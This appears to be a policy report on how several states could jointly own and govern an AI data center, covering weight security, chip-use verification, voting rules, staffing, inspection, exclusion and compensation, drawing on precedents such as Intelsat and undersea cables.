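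Chips are much easier to protect from theft than model weights. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests that existing data center security may already be enough for chips, but that weights need far stronger protection. RAND, an American research organization, defines five levels of security for weights. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) reports that in September 2024 no AI company had reached the third level, which should stop criminal groups and insiders. Companies may have improved since, but a shared data center has more insiders than a private one, because each partner's staff may have a legitimate reason to be there. A partner's government may also be behind a theft.

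A model's size gives its owners some protection against theft. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. Copying it out takes a little over two hours at one gigabit per second, but three months at one megabit per second. The owners can therefore slow a theft by limiting how much data may leave the machines that hold the weights. Scher and Thiergart suggest that governments could also jointly monitor the traffic in and out.

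### Users in other countries

Norway has leverage over satellite owners because few other places are so far north. An AI data center can serve users on the other side of the world, so its host country has to compete with any other country that has enough electricity.

The host of an AI data center still controls the building and the power connection, and the location matters in a war, as Iran's strikes on Amazon's data centers showed. But if the host shuts out a user, that user may be able to rent computing in another country, whereas a satellite owner can't easily replace an Arctic antenna.

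Remote use also makes it harder to exclude someone, because a customer can hide behind another company. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) reports that US export rules did not directly cover renting chips over the internet as of July 2026. The Commerce Department can restrict such rentals as a condition of a chip license, and a bill in Congress would give the department broader power.

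### The supplier's hold after construction

Only a few companies can supply a data center's most important parts. Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all advanced AI chips, three firms make the fast memory those chips need, and the Dutch firm ASML alone makes the most advanced chipmaking machines, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). Belfield (2024) found that many steps in the supply chain had only one to three companies, while each of the sensitive goods that nuclear export controls cover had 6 to 59 manufacturers.

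The cable industry is also concentrated, with four firms building most systems. But once a cable is working, its owners need relatively little from the builder apart from repairs and software, while a data center's owners have to return to their supplier every few years for new chips. The US government can therefore reconsider its terms long after construction, as it will when G42's approval expires in April 2027.

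Cutting off spare chips would probably do little damage at first. At an American university center with 1,056 Nvidia chips, staff had to replace only about 0.45 percent of them a year, Avellar and Grunewald report. At that rate, a cluster of 100,000 chips with no spares would lose about 2 percent of them in five years. The estimate rests on only six replacements, and the newer chips failed about twice as often as the older ones. Meta had 419 unplanned stoppages in 54 days while training a model on 16,384 chips, but Zeoli points out that this figure counts interruptions, not replaced chips.

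Withholding the next generation of chips, or software updates, would do more harm. In 2025, Nvidia released a version of its programming software that no longer supported a generation of chips launched eight years earlier. If a government ordered Nvidia to stop updates sooner, the chips would keep running, but their owners couldn't easily fix security flaws or use newer programs.

A supplier state could go further by requiring chips that stop working unless an authority keeps renewing their license. Ansari thinks this needs more research and doubts it is politically feasible, because many states would refuse equipment that a foreign government could switch off. Some researchers propose requiring several governments to agree before anyone could disable a chip, but nobody has worked out the details.

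### What inspectors can establish

On Svalbard, inspectors can compare an antenna's movements with a satellite's published orbit. Inspectors can't tell what a chip is doing by watching it, so they have to combine several kinds of evidence.

Inspectors can start by counting the chips and checking a sample of serial numbers against the owner's records. A count can mislead if they look only at the labels. In a 2026 US indictment, prosecutors accused three men linked to the server maker Super Micro of smuggling servers to China and showing inspectors dummy servers with copied serial numbers. Avellar and Grunewald therefore want inspectors to test whether the equipment works and to look for signs of tampering.

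A chip count is also out of date as soon as the inspectors leave, unless they can track later movements. They could monitor the entrances jointly with the operator, so that no chips come or go without their knowledge. Under arms control treaties, American and Soviet inspectors monitored the other country's missile plants this way. Cameras inside the hall could show whether anyone moves or alters the chips between visits. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already uses cameras in tamper-evident housings to watch nuclear material. Video is weaker evidence than a visit because a cheat might fake it, so Avellar and Grunewald suggest placing cameras in view of each other and asking staff to do unexpected things on camera.

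Power meters can reveal undeclared chips. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, a 2022 model, draw about 13 megawatts. If the owner declares 10,000 chips and the meter shows 20 megawatts, something else is using the other 7. The comparison is less useful if the hall also contains older chips or ordinary computers, and it can't show what the chips are doing.

Network traffic is better evidence of the type of work, because training across many chips needs fast connections between them. Scher and Thiergart propose dividing a cluster into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones between groups. The groups could still answer text requests but couldn't efficiently train a large model together. Inspectors could check the network equipment without seeing any code. The limit would suit partners who had agreed not to train large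 models, but it could slow permitted work such as generating video.

The hardware could also provide evidence of its own use and location. Some AI chips contain a secret key with which they can sign a statement about the software they are running, and anyone who trusts the manufacturer can verify the signature. The same key can help show where a chip is if a trusted server sends the chip a message and times the signed response. Light travels about 200 kilometers per millisecond in fiber, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds means the chip is within about 1,000 kilometers of the server. Nvidia is developing a location check of this kind. However, an attacker who extracted the key could impersonate the chip.

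### Adding up the chip-hours

Inspectors can use all this evidence to look for unexplained computing time. A data center with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. Suppose the inspectors can confirm how the operator used 6.9 million of them. A forbidden training run that needs a million chip-hours couldn't fit into the remaining 300,000, but the operator could spread it over four such months, so the inspectors have to keep a running total of unexplained chip-hours.

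Inspectors could check the operator's records by rerunning a random sample of the recorded work and comparing the results. If 50 of 1,000 entries are false, rerunning 60 gives about a 96 percent chance of catching at least one. This assumes that a false entry won't match when rerun and that the operator can't change the records after learning which ones the inspectors chose.

Inspectors can't check a data center they don't know about, a limit that *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) acknowledges. In Iraq, the IAEA's inspections of declared sites missed a secret nuclear weapons program. Koopmanschap and Barten expect satellite images to reveal most AI data centers of 10 megawatts or more, roughly 10,000 H100s, unless someone deliberately hides them. Smaller sites look much like other buildings. Partners in a shared data center know where it is, but one of them could still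 use what it learned there to train a model somewhere else.

### How researchers rated the methods

Three of the papers rate some of these methods, but they measure different things.

| Method | Rating |
|---|---|
| Counting chips on site | Scher and Thiergart: high feasibility, under 1 year. Ansari: usable now. Avellar and Grunewald: high effectiveness |
| Monitored entrances | Scher and Thiergart: high feasibility, under 2 years |
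| Remote video inspection | Avellar and Grunewald: medium effectiveness |
| Sensors for power use and network traffic | Scher and Thiergart: high feasibility, 1 to 3 years. Ansari: power meters usable now for rough checks |
| Signed reports on what chips run | Scher and Thiergart: medium feasibility, 1 to 4 years. Ansari: needs research |

Scher and Thiergart use "high" to mean that they know of no major technical hurdle, not that a method is hard to cheat. Their timelines cover design and installation, and assume political will comparable to that behind the US response to the September 11 attacks. They call their estimates quick and preliminary, and have low confidence in most of them.

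Avellar and Grunewald rate a method "high" if it would be hard to evade for a state-backed buyer, a company using a front, or a smuggling broker. They based the ratings on their own judgment and ran no tests. They rate on-site inspection "high" even though their paper describes the dummy servers, so that rating makes sense only if inspectors do more than read labels.

Ansari reviewed published research on 20 methods and rated how close each was to use, from available now to speculative. Where sources disagreed, he chose the more cautious rating. He judged in April 2026 that signed reports were better suited to checking single chips than to checking a training run across thousands of them.

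A companion paper, *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), rates 20 ways of overseeing models after training, and rates none as adequate against a highly capable operator backed by a state. This matters for a shared data center because the operator's home government may be one of the parties the others want to check. A second person rated seven of the methods again and agreed exactly on five. The agreement score was 0.74, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but it is uncertain with so few methods.

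### The secrecy objection

Owners of valuable models have the most reason to object to inspectors rerunning their jobs. Inspectors need a job's code and data, and often the model's weights, which they could copy or thieves could steal from them. Rivals could also learn how a company trains its models.

The partners could avoid looking at the work itself by relying on chip counts, entrance checks and power meters, which reveal little beyond the size of the operation, though that can be sensitive too. They could also run the sensitive checks on a separate cluster that all of them have examined and guard together. It would rerun a sample of the work and report only whether the records were true.

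Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, develop this idea using a literature review and 18 expert interviews. They describe six sources of evidence, three of them technical:

- security features inside the chips
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure power use and similar signals

The other three are whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Each could in principle expose cheating without the others, so a weakness in one wouldn't ruin the whole system. The proposal would limit the checks to projects that use thousands of chips for months, sparing smaller users. If a device could also shut chips down, several parties would have to approve its use.

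The replies are sound in principle, but companies and governments still have to build and test much of the equipment. Until they do, a capable cheat could probably get around the technical checks. The shared cluster is a tempting target because anyone who secretly controlled it could see every partner's secrets. Rival governments would also have to trust its chips, which come from the same few suppliers as all the others.

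Whistleblowing and interviews need little new technology and don't require inspectors to hold model weights. They would work much like Australia's staff at Pine Gap, who can notice a change because they are there every day. The value of both methods depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are to whoever ordered it.

How much secrecy partners must give up depends on the rule they want to check. If each partner only wants to confirm that it received its share of computing time, chip counts and the operator's job records may be enough. Checking a ban on designing weapons would require someone to examine the jobs themselves.

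## What the cases have in common, and rules for a shared data center

Partners in a shared data center can borrow most of their rules from older installations, but no single installation has a complete set. Governments and companies usually agreed on rules for voting, inspection or notice only after a dispute, and they almost never agreed in advance on what a partner would get if it was shut out.

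| Case | Who held title | Who controlled use | Who could inspect | Who was shut out, and by whom | Notice or compensation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miami cable, 1920 | Western Union | Western Union, if it could land | No agreed right | Western Union, by the US government | None |
| Yap, 1922 | Left open for the Guam cable | Japan and the United States, as equals | Nobody | Nobody, on paper | None agreed |
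| Intelsat, 1964 | Members, in undivided shares | A committee voting by share, with Comsat as manager | Members, for the accounts | Members that didn't pay, by the committee | Three months' notice to leave |
| Intelsat, 1973 | The organization | A board, with each vote capped at 40 percent | Members, for the accounts | Members that broke their duties, by the others | Three months' notice to leave, and the book value of the share |
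| Pine Gap | Australia the land, the United States most equipment | Both, mostly on American requests | Australian staff on site | Australians, from one American room | Three years' notice by either side |
| Svalbard | Station operators | Operators, under license | Norway | Military satellites, by Norway | Appeal to a Norwegian ministry |
| Neuquén | The province the land, China the station | China | Argentina, by arranged visit | Nobody | Five years' notice, for a proven cause |
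| Tarawa | China the station | China | Not public | China, which left when Kiribati recognized Taiwan | About three weeks |
| Swedish contracts | Mostly the Swedish Space Corporation | China, as a tenant | The landlord, with little success | China, by the landlord | Contracts ran to their end |
| Pacific Light | PLDC four fiber pairs, Google and Meta one each | Google and Meta | US agencies | PLDC, by the US government | Seven weeks to object, no compensation |
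| SeaMeWe-6 | The consortium | The consortium | No public right | HMN Tech as builder, by the members under US pressure | None reported |
| Chile to Hong Kong cable | Not built | Not built | Not built | China Mobile so far, by Chile under US pressure | None |
| US terminal equipment rules | The equipment's owner | Its operator | The FCC, mainly through reports | Adversary-controlled companies, by the FCC | Existing equipment may stay |
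| EU gigafactories | The consortium behind each one | The consortium, subject to a public veto | The EU, for its share | Foreign companies that miss the conditions, by the EU | Left to each hosting agreement |
| Abu Dhabi campus | Probably G42 | OpenAI and Oracle | Not public | Companies missing from a US list, by the US government | G42's approval ends in April 2027 |

### Patterns and exceptions

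PLDC owned four of Pacific Light's six fiber pairs and, according to the FCC (2022), held about two-thirds of the votes on the equipment that all the pairs share. But it can't use any of its fibers to reach the United States. In early Intelsat, the members other than the United States had only 39 percent of the votes, but they could block any important decision if they voted together.

Intelsat's voting rules constrained the United States, the member best able to shut the others out. PLDC's votes constrained Google and Meta, but not the government that refused the license. Votes protect a partner from its co-owners but do little against a state outside the contract. The states that could exclude a partner from a data center should therefore sign the agreement themselves, even if companies provide the money.

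A partner's say also depended on having something the others still needed. The United States couldn't run a global satellite network without foreign ground stations. Argentina had a site that China wanted, but it let construction begin before its Congress voted and got very little oversight in return. A host loses most of its leverage once the installation is built, while a chip supplier keeps its leverage longer.

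Ownership did help where the owner could remove the property. When the Australian Government (1963) agreed to host an American naval radio station, the United States kept title to its equipment and could remove it without paying export duties. PLDC can't do much with fibers on the seabed, but a chip owner can take its chips out of a data center if the host allows it.

Each of the strongest inspection rights belongs to a single government. Norway alone inspects Svalbard's antennas, and the United States alone inspects Pacific Light. Intelsat gave every member an equal right to inspect, but only the accounts. At Pine Gap, two governments watch the same work under secret rules. Three states that want to inspect a data center together will have to combine these arrangements.

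### An invented data center

A hypothetical data center has 100,000 chips. State A pays 60 percent of the cost, and its companies supply the chips. State B hosts the site and pays 25 percent, and state C pays 15 percent. A company that the three states own jointly runs the machines. In this example, the chips and the network between them cost $4 billion and lose their value evenly over four years, a period toward the short end of the estimates.

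| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | $2.4 billion | $1 billion | $600 million |
| Share of the chips | 60,000 | 25,000 | 15,000 |
| The same share as days a year with the whole cluster | 219 | 91 | 55 |
| Value lost each month | $50 million | $20.8 million | $12.5 million |

The partners should fix their shares of computing time in advance, as EuroHPC and Germany do with JUPITER, instead of voting on them every year. A partner with a guaranteed share has much less to lose in a vote.

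A large training run may need the whole cluster, so the partners would sometimes take turns. If C had one 55-day turn a year, it could wait 310 days and then be shut out the day before its turn began. With four evenly spaced turns of about 14 days each, it would never wait more than about 77 days. C would have to pause a long training run between turns and store the unfinished model safely, but that is a minor drawback compared with the protection.

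### Votes

The 1964 Intelsat agreement, published by the UK Foreign Office, required the votes for an important decision to exceed the largest member's votes by at least 12.5. In the invented data center, where A has 60 votes, B has 25 and C has 15, that means 72.5 votes. A can reach that total with either B or C. B and C can block A only if they act together, and they can't pass anything without A. Intelsat lowered the margin to 8.5 for some decisions after 60 days, but that would change nothing here, because C's 15 votes already exceed the 12.5 margin.

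Intelsat's permanent agreement capped any governor's vote at 40 percent. Suppose the partners copy the cap and divide A's surplus of 20 votes between B and C in proportion to what they paid. B then has 37.5 votes and C has 22.5, so together they can outvote A on anything that a simple majority decides. Because any two partners can outvote the third on these decisions, C has as much voting power as A, even though C paid $600 million and A paid $2.4 billion.

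The actual text of INTELSAT (1971) instead divides the surplus equally, which gives B 35 votes and C 25, and normally requires two-thirds of the votes for substantive decisions. A and B can reach two-thirds together, but A and C have only 65 votes, so C's vote would never make a difference.

| Rule | Votes of A, B and C | A alone | A and B | A and C | B and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority, votes by payment | 60, 25, 15 | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails |
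| A's votes plus 12.5 | 60, 25, 15 | Fails | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Cap of 40, surplus by payment, simple majority | 40, 37.5, 22.5 | Fails | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Cap of 40, surplus shared equally, two-thirds | 40, 35, 25 | Fails | Passes | Fails | Fails |

Intelsat's permanent rule also required the support of at least four governors, or of all but three. In a data center with three partners, the first test would be impossible to meet and the second would require no votes. The drafters wrote the rule for a board of about twenty, so a small group can't simply copy it.

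The 1964 rule suits this data center best. A probably won't supply the chips and most of the money if the others can outvote it, and B and C would have little reason to join if A could decide everything alone. The rule should cover the budget, the choice of operator, new partners and the purchase of new chips. A few decisions, such as changing the division of computing time or allowing military work, should require all three partners to agree.

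The partners should write the rule as "A and at least one other partner", without a numerical threshold. Suppose C sold three points of its share to A. A would have 63 votes and C would have 12, and their total of 75 would fall just short of the 75.5 required. C's vote would no longer affect important decisions, and B would gain a veto that nobody had intended.

The most likely failure is that A wins the support of whichever partner asks for less in return. C might back A on every vote in exchange for extra computing time, which would leave B paying 25 percent of the bill with no influence. Requiring all three partners to approve any change in how computing time is divided would prevent the most obvious bribe, though A could still offer favors outside the project.

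### Staff

Pine Gap is the best model for staffing, because Australians there see the work as it happens. In the data center, engineers from B and C would sit on every shift of the team that schedules jobs. Filling one post day and night takes about five people, since a week has 168 hours and staff also need leave and training, so B and C would each have to send about five engineers per post.

A would want to vet engineers who have access to the machines, because they might be able to copy a model's weights. Google's agreement with the U.S. Department of Justice is an example of strict vetting. Google submits a list of everyone who can reach the American equipment over the network, the agencies have 60 days to approve it, and Google must immediately cut off anyone they reject.

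If A had that power over its partners' staff, it could shut them out of the control room without announcing it. The contract should therefore let A object to a particular candidate but not to the post itself, and give A 30 days to decide. If A rejected three candidates in a row for the same post, the partners would treat this as an exclusion, and the rules on compensation would apply.

The rules for these posts should also be public. The rules at Pine Gap are secret, and even Australia's Joint Standing Committee on Treaties had to ask the defense minister for a copy.

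This arrangement would probably fail through neglect. Good engineers are expensive, and C might soon fill its post with a contractor who watches the screens without understanding them. The partners should count only the people who can read the job schedule, since a total that includes guards, like Pine Gap's, is a poor measure of oversight.

### Entry

Google controls access to every owner's cage at Pacific Light's landing station in California, but three states sharing a data center would probably not let one of them control access for all three.

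Each partner should control the door to its own chips. Anyone in the room with the power, cooling and network controls can stop the work of all three partners, so that room should open only when staff from two of them are present. The same rule should cover remote changes to the controls. In a fire, the host's emergency crews would have to enter at once. Google has a workable rule for such cases. It can let people in without prior approval in an emergency but must explain to the agencies within 10 days what happened.

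The host also controls entry at its border. The Yap convention guaranteed Americans free entry. It also exempted their cables from permits, which B would not accept today. Argentina kept its labor and safety laws at Neuquén, and B could do the same. In return, B would promise to decide on visas and clear equipment through customs within a fixed number of days.

Slow paperwork is the most likely way for B to break this promise, because B could always blame an overworked office. Argentina stalled a Chinese telescope by leaving its parts in port. If customs held a $1 billion shipment of new chips for three months, the chips would lose $62.5 million in value. The contract could require B to pay for any such loss after the deadline, whatever the reason for the delay.

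### Inspection

Google's security agreement is also the most detailed precedent for inspection. If officials come without notice in an urgent case, Google has 24 hours to give them access to everything they need. For the yearly audit, Google proposes two firms, and the agencies can reject either one and ask for other names.

The main change is to give these rights to all three partners. Each could visit on 48 hours' notice, and the right to approve the auditor could rotate, so that C has it every third year. Every audit report should go to all the partners at the same time. Otherwise A could read a report about B that C never sees.

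Most of C's inspections would be simple, because C mainly needs to know that it is getting its 15 percent, or 10.8 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. A count of the chips and the operator's job records would usually be enough. A ban on a particular use is much harder to enforce because inspectors would have to learn what the jobs are for.

Under its treaty, Intelsat could sell specialized services, such as satellite links for weather data, but not for military purposes. Members could build separate satellites for national security. The partners could likewise keep military work out of the shared building. That would spare the inspectors many arguments about secrecy and might make the site a less attractive target in a war, though Iran's strikes on commercial data centers show that it would not guarantee the site's safety.

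A would probably still ask for a closed area, like the American room at Pine Gap, and its size would matter a great deal. If the partners had banned unannounced training runs of a million chip-hours or more, A could complete one in a little over eight days on 5,000 hidden chips, but would need almost 14 months on 100. A closed room for 100 chips would therefore be tolerable, but one for 5,000 would make the rest of the inspections nearly pointless.

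Inspection is most likely to fail when an inspector finds something and nobody can act on it. Argentina has no court to go to over Neuquén, and the Yap convention did not create one. Intelsat's permanent agreement sent legal disputes to three arbitrators. Each side chose one, and those two chose the third, who presided. A side couldn't block the case by refusing to choose, because the chairman of a standing panel of legal experts would then choose for it. Even if every step took as long as the rules allowed, the tribunal would be complete in about 100 days, soon enough to matter during the life of a chip.

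### Shutting a partner out

Suppose A's security agencies decide, a year after the data center opens, that C is too close to a rival power. A could forbid its companies to supply or service any machine that C uses. If the partners have not agreed on how to handle this, C's 15,000 chips would sit idle, like PLDC's fibers. C would lose $12.5 million in value every month, and A and B would gain nothing.

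A long review could ruin C's investment even if it ends well. Pacific Light's 57-month wait was 19 percent of a 25-year cable license, but it is longer than the 48-month life assumed for these chips. Google got temporary permission to use its route to Taiwan after almost three years, when such chips would have lost about three-quarters of their value.

Reviews don't have to take that long. The FCC (2026) acted on Hawaiian Islands Fiber Link, a much less contentious cable, in July 2026, apparently about eight months after the application. For the data center, A should finish its review of B and C before anyone orders chips, when a refusal would still cost little.

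A later review should follow four rules:

- A gives C its reasons in writing, and C has 50 days to answer. The Pacific Light applicants had that long to oppose the agencies' recommendation.
- C keeps using its chips during the review under temporary conditions, as Google did on the route to Taiwan, unless A shows the arbitrators that there is an emergency.
- A decides within six months. If it doesn't, the partners treat C as excluded and A has to buy its share.
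- If A bars C, the other partners use C's chips immediately and pay C rent until the purchase is complete.

The six-month deadline is adapted from Google's agreement, which treats silence as approval in one narrow case. If the agencies ask for more information and then let the extended deadline pass, Google may go ahead. A's security agencies would be very unlikely to accept that rule for a foreign government. Under the six-month rule, missing the deadline would cost A money but wouldn't force it to accept a partner it distrusts.

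No contract can reliably stop a future government of A from changing its export laws, so the rules penalize exclusion instead of forbidding it. The voting rules add to the penalty because, with C gone, A would need B's agreement to every important decision, even if A took over C's entire share. B would gain the most from the exclusion and might quietly encourage it.

A partner can also change owners after the others have accepted it. PLDC's four fiber pairs passed from Hong Kong steel and property interests to Dr. Peng while the project was under way, according to Data Center Dynamics' *White House's Team Telecom recommends FCC block US-Hong Kong cable*. If C held its share through a company, that company should report any new foreign owner above 5 percent within 10 days, as Google agreed to do. US agencies took until June 2020 to recommend excluding PLDC under its new owner, so the company's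 report should also trigger a review with a deadline.

The rules are most likely to fail if A excludes C without calling it exclusion. A could delay an export license for C's replacement chips, or let its officials hint at sanctions, as American diplomats did over SeaMeWe-6. Chile has kept a Chinese cable waiting for most of a year without refusing it. The contract should therefore define exclusion by its effect. If C loses more than half of its computing time for 60 days because of an action by A's government, C could demand the purchase.

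### Leaving

A partner may also want to leave. The notice periods at Pine Gap and Neuquén are too long for chips. Intelsat's three months is a better starting point, but it gives the remaining partners too little time to find new money or users. Six months would be reasonable for A and C.

B should give a year's notice because its departure would close the site. A and C would have to move 75,000 chips to another country, and B would have to let the chips leave without export duties, as Australia agreed to do with the American radio station's equipment. If A's export rules prevent C from taking its chips home, A should buy them.

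Under Intelsat's permanent agreement, a member that gave notice of withdrawal immediately lost its votes but still had to pay its share of contracts the organization had already approved. Both rules suit a shared data center because they stop a departing partner from blocking new chip purchases or refusing to pay its share of those already approved.

The partners would also have to settle who keeps the models, and they should do so before each joint training run because nobody can take back a copy of the weights. Each could keep a full copy, or they could divide the encrypted weights so that no partner could use them alone, as Forethought proposes for an international AI project. Dividing the weights protects the others from a partner that leaves on bad terms, but a partner that leaves on good terms would also have nothing it could use, so the others should compensate it for its share of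 the training cost.

Notice periods tend to fail in a crisis. China left Tarawa about three weeks after Kiribati recognized Taiwan, and a government that believes it is about to go to war won't wait a year. The Yap convention forbade Japan to expropriate American communications property, and B could likewise promise not to expropriate the chips. The partners could also limit their losses by keeping copies of their data and unfinished models in their own countries.

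### Compensation

The 1964 Intelsat agreement covered what a departing member owed, but its withdrawal article set no payment for the member's share. Under the permanent agreement, INTELSAT calculated this payment by taking the original cost of everything it owned, subtracting depreciation and debts, and multiplying the result by the member's share. Even expelled members received this amount.

Under that formula, C would get $450 million if A barred it after one year, $300 million after two and $150 million after three, assuming no debts. Three parts of the Intelsat rule need to change for chips.

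**Who pays.** Intelsat itself paid, so all the remaining members shared the cost. If A and B divided the $450 million in proportion to their shares, B would owe about $132 million for a decision A made. A should pay all of it and receive C's chips.

**When to pay.** Intelsat could repay a former member over the same period in which the others recovered their investment. A data center's chips would be nearly worthless by the end of such a period. Founders that didn't join Intelsat's permanent agreement were paid sooner, within 90 days of accepting its offer. If a founder disputed the amount, Intelsat set the offered sum aside for it until the dispute ended. A could provide similar security in advance with a bank guarantee that starts at $600 million and falls by $12.5 million a month.

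If A bars C from the data center, A should pay C the book value of C's chips or their market price, whichever is higher. Suppose chips are scarce after two years, and C's have a book value of $300 million but would sell for 70 percent of their original cost, or $420 million. If A had to pay only book value, it could bar C and gain $120 million. Paying the higher amount creates the opposite temptation if chips become cheap, because C could provoke its own exclusion to get more than its chips are worth. C should therefore get the lower amount if the arbitrators find that it broke the rules.

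A might refuse to pay, and C would have trouble suing because states are often immune in foreign courts. In their agreement with the US government, Google and its subsidiary gave up any immunity they might ever acquire as an arm of a foreign state. The clause matters little for Google, but the same promise from A, B and C would be essential. The bank guarantee would still protect C better, provided the bank is in a country that A can't easily pressure.
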